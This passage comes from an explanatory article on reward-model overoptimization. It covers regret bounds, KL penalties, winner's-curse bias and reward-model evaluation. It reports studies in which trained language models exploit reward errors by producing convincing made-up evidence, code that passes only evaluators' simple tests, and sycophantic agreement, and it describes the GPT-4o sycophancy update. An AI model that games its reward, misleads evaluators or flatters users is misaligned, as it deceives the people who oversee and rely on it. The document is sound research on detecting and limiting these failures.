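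Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low test error rules out such an outcome. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy, 1 for the worst, and in proportion between them. Their first result is reassuring. Suppose that every possible output has some chance of appearing in the data. Then for any regret $L$ above zero, there is an error level $\epsilon$ so small that every reward model with an average error below it leads to a policy with regret below $L$. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition becomes

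$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\,\min_y D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ in the data, and $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the range of true values. The trouble is the minimum. In the example, the rarest kind of answer has a probability of 0.0001, so keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.000007. The reward model's error of 0.0003 is more than 40 times too large. A real chatbot can write so many different answers that the rarest have probabilities far smaller than this. The condition can't be relaxed much either, since Fluri and colleagues show that it is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible.

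The second result starts from any fixed error $\epsilon$. If some policy has a regret of at least $L$ but uses only outputs that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, then that policy is optimal for some reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$. One such model gives those outputs the top score and scores all the others correctly. Collecting different data may not help. If the permitted error is 1% and there are more than 100 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one style must make up less than 1% of the data, however the developers choose the data.

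A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the error is low enough, the trained policy is sure to be better than the base policy, unless the base policy was already the best choice under the penalty. But when the data come from the base policy, a reward model can pass the error test and still lead to high regret if every prompt has some bad answer that this policy gives rarely enough. In a summary of the research, Lukas Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition, and gives the example of a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji.

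These are worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one damaging reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Only experiments can show how often the damage happens in practice.

### How true value rises and then falls

Tracking true value throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This gold model compared pairs of outputs and always chose the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and recorded how the gold reward changed.

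The gold model's judgments were perfectly repeatable and its score was the true value by definition, so in a survey researcher's terms, the ratings had perfect reliability and validity. The gold reward still rose and then fell, because the small models had learned the gold model's preferences only approximately.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

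$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $c$ sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2c)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4c)$. If $a$ were 1 and $c$ were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates, and the gold reward would return to its starting value at 25 nats. Halving $c$ would double the peak gain and move the peak to 25 nats.

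Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $c$, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

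Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, just as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

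They attribute most of the decline to outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

New data from the current policy should therefore help, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much. If developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train an equally good reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

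$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - c\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - c\ln d) + c\,d\ln k.$$

The benefit grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

The same pattern had already appeared with human judges instead of a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Optimization greatly improved the summaries at first. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. When the researchers optimized harder against a reward model, people's preference for the summaries peaked and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human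 preferences.

Careless labeling is an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained the labelers and monitored their work. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports it in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey also cites a proof that it is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs, including best-of-N.

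How soon the decline comes varies a great deal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on stories that Reddit users had voted on, and used its choices to train smaller judges. The policies then wrote two new stories for each prompt and learned from a small judge's choice between them. In one set of runs, when the researchers made the penalty for moving away from the base policy 50 times weaker, the peak gold rating rose from about 380 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which ranks competitors by their wins against one another. Within the range they tested, weaker penalties generally gave better results.

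In other runs in the same study, performance did fall after peaking. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and one with 8 billion at around step 130, while two smaller policies were still near their best at the end, after about 460 steps. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they compared only two sizes, and their reward models gave scores without reasoning.

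### When a KL penalty fails to protect true value

A KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues proved, because very high scores then cost almost nothing in KL divergence. Suppose that the base policy produces an output with score $t$ with probability $q$, and that a new policy produces it with probability $p = 5/t$. If other outputs score about zero on average, the average score rises by about 5 points, and the cost in KL divergence is roughly

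$$p \ln \frac{p}{q}.$$

Suppose the tail is heavy, such as $q = 1/t^3$. The new policy can raise its average score by 5 points by using an output that scores 1,000 in 0.5% of its answers, which adds only about 0.07 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. With an output that scores a million, the same gain adds about 0.0001 nats. If those scores are errors, true value doesn't improve, because nearly all the policy's answers stay the same.

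With a light tail such as $q = e^{-t}$, the output that scores 1,000 is so improbable that gaining the same 5 points takes about 5 nats. Going further into the tail doesn't reduce that amount. The penalty then limits how much reward a policy can gain from errors. If errors are also independent of quality, most of the improvement available for a small penalty comes from outputs that are really better.

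Kwa and colleagues sampled real reward models' scores on chatbot text and found signs of light tails, but random samples rarely include the most extreme scores. They therefore also searched for strings that would get an extreme score from Starling 7B. The best one scored only about 2 points above average and was very improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

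So the evidence favors light tails, but a light tail alone does not prevent a weaker penalty from ruining the policy. This happened in the example of the dangerous request, where no score exceeds 3 and a heavy tail is therefore impossible. The reward model made errors only on harmful answers, so its errors depended on quality. Real reward models are probably closer to this case, since their errors tend to be concentrated on particular kinds of output.

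*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes another penalty, which replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, but it doesn't ensure that a higher reward reflects better outputs.

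In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selection rule to each prompt. A KL penalty weights outputs by an exponential function of their score, while a more cautious rule weights them by the score itself. In the example, the cautious rule would leave the unusual style at 0.03% of answers. But it can also reject good candidates when the high scores are deserved. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate the shape of the prompt's score distribution and choose a rule between these two extremes. This did better than one fixed rule across tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference. They use "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to a fixed maximum, which is not how Kwa and colleagues use the term.

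### Predicted gains that do not exist

Governments and companies run a similar risk when they use a fitted model both to choose an action and to predict how well it will work. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example, which can be pictured as choosing a drug dose. Suppose the benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, and new data would give the same line. The analyst chooses the maximum dose because the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 there, but the actual benefit is 0.

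A reliability check would not catch this error, because the fitted line is stable. Choosing the dose with one half of the data and evaluating it with a line fitted to the other half would not catch it either, because both halves give the same line. Splitting the data corrects for luck in a simple product test because the second half contains real outcomes for the chosen version, but it doesn't correct for an error that both models share.

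Bastani and colleagues then tested a real use of the method. Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities, and earlier researchers had trained models to predict who would find work where. Using those predictions, they reported that better assignments could raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the American data, with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees. In the simulation, each person's chance of finding work was

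$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{effect of the person}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{effect of the location}).$$

Some people and some locations did better than others, but no person was especially suited to any location. If every location is full, moving people around changes who finds work but not how many people are expected to find it, so the true gain from better matching was zero.

The standard method nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%. All three types of prediction model tested overstated the benefit, and the type used in one of the original studies overstated it most. Refitting the models on resampled data reduced the false gain for some types but did not reliably remove it. The models passed the usual accuracy checks, but the assignment procedure had selected the combinations of person and place where their predictions were too high.

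An unbiased alternative uses only real outcomes. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, analysts can look at the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose assignment was unlikely. But with 43 equally large locations, only about 23 out of 1,000 refugees would match, so analysts must choose between a precise estimate that is biased and an unbiased one that is too noisy to contradict it.

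Most researchers seem to choose the precise method, which uses a model's predictions to measure how much a decision improved. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement this way. Of those 53, 25 defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability.

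Bastani and colleagues note that the simulation doesn't show that matching refugees to cities is useless. After they shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues reanalyzed the data from their own study, one of the originals, with methods that remain valid when the prediction model is wrong. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) reports gains of a consistent size, statistically significant in most cases. The original conclusion may well be right, but the first method would have produced a large estimated gain either way.

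### Why similar accuracy can lead to different policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons on which it picks the same winner as the raters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in the training data. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For every pairing, they compared the gain from optimizing against the substitute with the gain from optimizing against the gold model.

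More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The lower correlation for PPO makes sense if stronger optimization takes the policy further from the outputs in the test.

How informative the test is also depends on which answers it compares and which prompts it uses. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the test compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, it was most informative when the test compared one of the best answers with a middling one, which is the range where a strongly optimized policy has to improve. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but accuracy on ordinary chat prompts correlated at only 0.29 with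 those results.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, reports a similar result. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies with PPO. The match between reward model and policy had a larger effect. When the two started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger policies.

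In the creative writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of direct comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead was clearly larger than chance in the comparisons would explain. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

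The same thing happened within a single judge's training. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

All these rankings depend on the gold judge, which by then may have been rating stories unlike those it had learned from. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's policy, taken at its peak, began with the same line. The gold judge had learned from stories by many different people, so its high ratings for thousands of stories with near-identical openings may have been guesses too. A different AI judge compared stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle whether the rankings are right.

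## How raters' errors grow on outputs trained to win approval

In the calculations so far, raters make the same mistakes after training as before, and the harm comes from overrated outputs becoming more common. But raters' error rate also depends on what they are judging. Most raters would catch a wrong answer that contradicts itself, but fewer would catch one with a consistent argument and a plausible quotation. Training on approval makes the second kind more common.

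Suppose raters either approve an answer or reject it. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A = c\,h + (1-c)\,f.$$

A developer who has measured $h$ and $f$ on answers with known solutions can turn this around and estimate correctness from approval alone:

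$$c = \frac{A-f}{h-f}.$$

This works like the economists' calibration factor, and it fails for a similar reason. Suppose half of a base policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so approval is 60%. After training, approval rises to 72.5%, and the formula implies that 81% of answers are now correct. But approval would also be 72.5% if still only half of the answers were correct and training had just made raters approve 65% of the wrong ones.

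In the first equation, an extra percentage point of correctness raises approval by $h-f$ points, and an extra point on the false positive rate raises it by $1-c$ points. These are 0.4 and 0.5 at the start of the example, so training rewards more convincing wrong answers slightly more than extra right ones. Once the false positive rate has reached 65%, an extra point of correctness raises approval by only 0.15 points. If 95% of the answers were correct, an extra point on the false positive rate would raise approval by just 0.05 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

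### Misleading a reward model and misleading people

When a policy exploits an error in the reward model, people may still see that the outputs are bad, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment. Developers can then reject the policy, or collect new comparisons of the policy's outputs to correct the reward model. If the outputs also mislead raters, the new comparisons will contain the same error. Spot checks may not reveal it either, since the same outputs can mislead developers.

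*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect on people. The model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. It also wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. The researchers could measure correctness without relying on their evaluators, because several readers with no time limit had already determined the answers to the questions and each programming problem had its own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

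The researchers hired 45 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate answers to questions about a passage, and kept 35 after a practice round. To evaluate programs, they kept 10 of 20 students who knew Python. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own test inputs. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had written them.

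The researchers trained the question-answering model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, separately against two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming. Because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, the researchers instead gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't.

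| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a shift toward easier or harder items doesn't explain the rise.

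The evaluators had not become careless either. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

Both versions of the question-answering model produced made-up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's looked convincing. The trained model's arguments also supported its answer more consistently, whereas the original's might support one choice and then switch to the other. On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators could not follow them and relied on tests instead. One such program passed every test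 its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and evaluators could easily find its bug.

The programming reward would have looked like a good substitute for a human evaluator. It correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). But their verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with correctness. If the evaluators' random errors are independent, averaging the verdicts of a very large panel would raise that figure only to about

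$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.63}} \approx 0.62.$$

The remaining gap comes from errors that the evaluators share, such as trusting a program because it passes a few simple tests. A reward that imitates the evaluators well will contain those errors too.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. In question answering, their arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, even though the answers had improved. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the misleading behavior.

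### A replication with the opposite result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the question-answering setup left out most of the information needed to answer correctly. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, at most 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged this text too short to settle the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. When the researchers reran the training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

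The model had almost no way to raise $c$ in the approval equation, and the reward model could not check whether an answer was right, so higher scores could come only from arguments that sounded better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward increased. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but some other difference, perhaps the newer model, prevented the decline.

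They reran only the setting with the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They report that the original team considers the limited information part of the design, because real judges often lack the time or access to check a long source.

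The criticism makes the question-answering results a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people, but the measurements of human error are still valid. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often after training than before, so human error rates can change this much when a reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training, since the model received most problems in full and its reward depended on running the code. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the underlying risk plausible, particularly for future models.

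### Confident answers

Shapira and colleagues' covariance result showed that training spreads any trait that goes along with high scores. Confidence is one of the best documented traits that make raters overlook errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to be assertive in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked which outputs contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

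| Style | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of it in the assertive ones (2.2% versus 24.6%). The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the differences among their own rates for the three styles could be partly chance, but the gap between the two groups on assertive outputs is too large for that. The gap became visible only when better-resourced raters checked the outputs again. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers had agreed with one another fairly well about factual errors.

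Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since people may find an answer more assertive because it is good. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. This is weak evidence about training, because the two models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a model can get high ratings without sounding so assertive.

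### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. An AI model labeled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. These small effects are consistent with the weak preference for validating answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in the same dataset.

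A preference for sycophantic replies can be small on average but larger on hard questions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user and was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a reward model. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

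Those crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and had no access to the internet, so their errors show how hard it is to detect a well-argued falsehood. People may judge differently when the flattery is about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. Participants whose actions it endorsed rated the responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. They were also surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. The pattern was the same among 804 people who read about invented conflicts, which the researchers had chosen because other people judged the user to be in the wrong. In such cases the output can change the opinion the rater uses to judge it.

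In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

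Raters' approval of flattery has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies about personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People rated neutral or affirming replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The default had no special instructions, one version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to flatter, mildly or strongly. In two studies of about 200 people each, participants either discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others,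 but the two flattering versions did no better than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference.

These results complicate the earlier example in which every extra unit of flattery raised the rating. If ratings peak at a moderate level of agreement, training will push a policy toward that peak and not beyond it. The peak can still be far from the most accurate behavior. In Naveed and Fain's study, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time and the accurate version 81.9% when a simulated user kept disputing their answers to factual questions. Extra flattery may have won no higher ratings because earlier training had already brought the default close to the peak, but the study does not test this.

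### Length and complicated language

In Hosking and colleagues' data, longer responses got higher ratings until repetition became a problem. Longer answers may be more complete, so this correlation does not prove that raters are making a mistake. The same paper cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's chatty, wordy style. Wen and colleagues cite a clearer case of harm from training, in which a model optimized against a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes produced long answers of lower quality.

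Complicated language seems to hide some flaws and not others. When models wrote in long words and technical terms, Hosking and colleagues found repetition in 15.2% of the outputs, but crowdworkers noticed it in only 3.2%. When models had no style instruction, Hosking and colleagues found it in 5.1% and crowdworkers in 3.2%. But the complicated outputs contained slightly fewer factual errors than those in simple language (18.6% compared with 25.0%), so a rater who took technical language as a sign of accuracy would not have been badly misled in this sample.

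### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

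The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data, and a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the shift.

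Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good test results, and it decided to release the update.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It said such a model could be unsafe for reasons including concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and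 had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. A flattering answer that earns a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the test too. There were few expert testers, but they judged the model against written principles that discourage sycophancy, so they had a chance of noticing sycophancy that users' ratings didn't reveal.

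The episode is weaker evidence about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has caused misleading behavior in real products, but distinguish it from training on annotators' judgments. An annotator gains little from praise for a stranger's business plan. OpenAI's accounts also do not separate the effect of the new click-based reward from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift the reward caused.

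### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models now vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-4o to 2026 releases, up to 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with several Claude models close to zero. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, these figures are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

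The 14 models gave way most often to users who seemed least open to disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed very open to it. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the rate rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

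Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this. In Naveed and Fain's tests, instructions alone raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure by 22 points, so by default the model was giving up answers it could defend. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when it was instructed to flatter strongly.

Earlier models had a similar problem with personal advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit posts about disputes in which other readers had concluded that the poster was at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. This test differs too much from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' newer one for the two figures to show a trend. The near-zero rates in the newer test show that a widely used chatbot can avoid most inappropriate agreement, at least on messages like the ones in that test, but the results don't show which training choices made the difference.

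### When approval tracks quality

Training on approval can improve models. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, it produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, six of ten types of error lowered the overall ratings, and the other four were too rare to matter much. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them by much less. Raters therefore penalized most kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual errors, which are among the most important.

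Some of what looks like bias is part of the true value, since people in a discussion reasonably want respect. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in the quality of participants' final emails or in how often people changed their opinions. On those tasks, the accurate version satisfied participants somewhat less and had no measurable benefit. It would probably do better on a task where being wrong has consequences, such as a medical question.

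Higher stakes seem to make some groups of raters more careful but not others. Among the crowdworkers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, the margin in favor of the more validating answer fell from 12.5 percentage points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. Among Chatbot Arena's users, who judge answers to their own questions, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

Optimizing for a reward that is only partly right can reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among a model's answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's error. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' errors more often and gave more feedback that flattered their work. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not its only source.

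Sharma and colleagues also instructed a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of 4,096 answers about each misconception. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model made the answers more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness made the selection. In many of those cases, the candidates included truthful answers, but the reward model chose more persuasive false ones.

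## What reliability checks miss and what to test instead

A survey researcher vetting AI ratings would probably first check whether raters repeat their own judgments, whether they agree with one another, and how large the standard errors are. These checks all measure random error, but policies mostly exploit errors that repeat, so ratings can pass every check and still be a bad optimization target.

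### What the familiar checks guarantee

When raters score the same answers twice and the two sets of scores match, the ratings contain little random error. But a rater who likes flattery likes it both times, so matching scores don't show whether the rater is rewarding flattery or quality. A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so its test–retest reliability is perfect no matter what it has learned to reward.

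Few AI teams run even a test–retest check. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found test–retest figures in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Teams check agreement between raters far more often, but a shared bias can raise agreement.

Take the earlier example in which an answer has quality $q$ and flattery $a$, each with a variance of 1, and raters score it $q + 0.2a$. Now give each rater an independent random error with a variance of 0.26. The correlation between two raters is

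$$\frac{1 + 0.2^2}{1 + 0.2^2 + 0.26} = \frac{1.04}{1.30} = 0.80.$$

If the raters ignored flattery, their agreement would be $1/1.26$, or 0.79. The bias raises agreement slightly because both raters respond to flattery in the same way, and a stronger bias raises it further. The last column below shows how well the average of a very large panel tracks true value, which is still $q - 0.2a$.

| Weight raters give to flattery | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of panel average with true value |
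|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Hiring more raters doesn't reduce a bias they share. Averaging 25 raters instead of using one raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.99, but the average still gives flattery a weight of 0.2. Dropping the raters who most often disagree with the rest could even make a bias worse, if those raters are the few who look up citations.

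Agreement also depends on which answers the raters see. Once training has brought every answer up to the quality ceiling, the answers differ only in flattery, and the correlation between two raters falls to $0.04/0.30$, or 0.13. The raters' habits have not changed, but an agreement figure from before training no longer describes their ratings.

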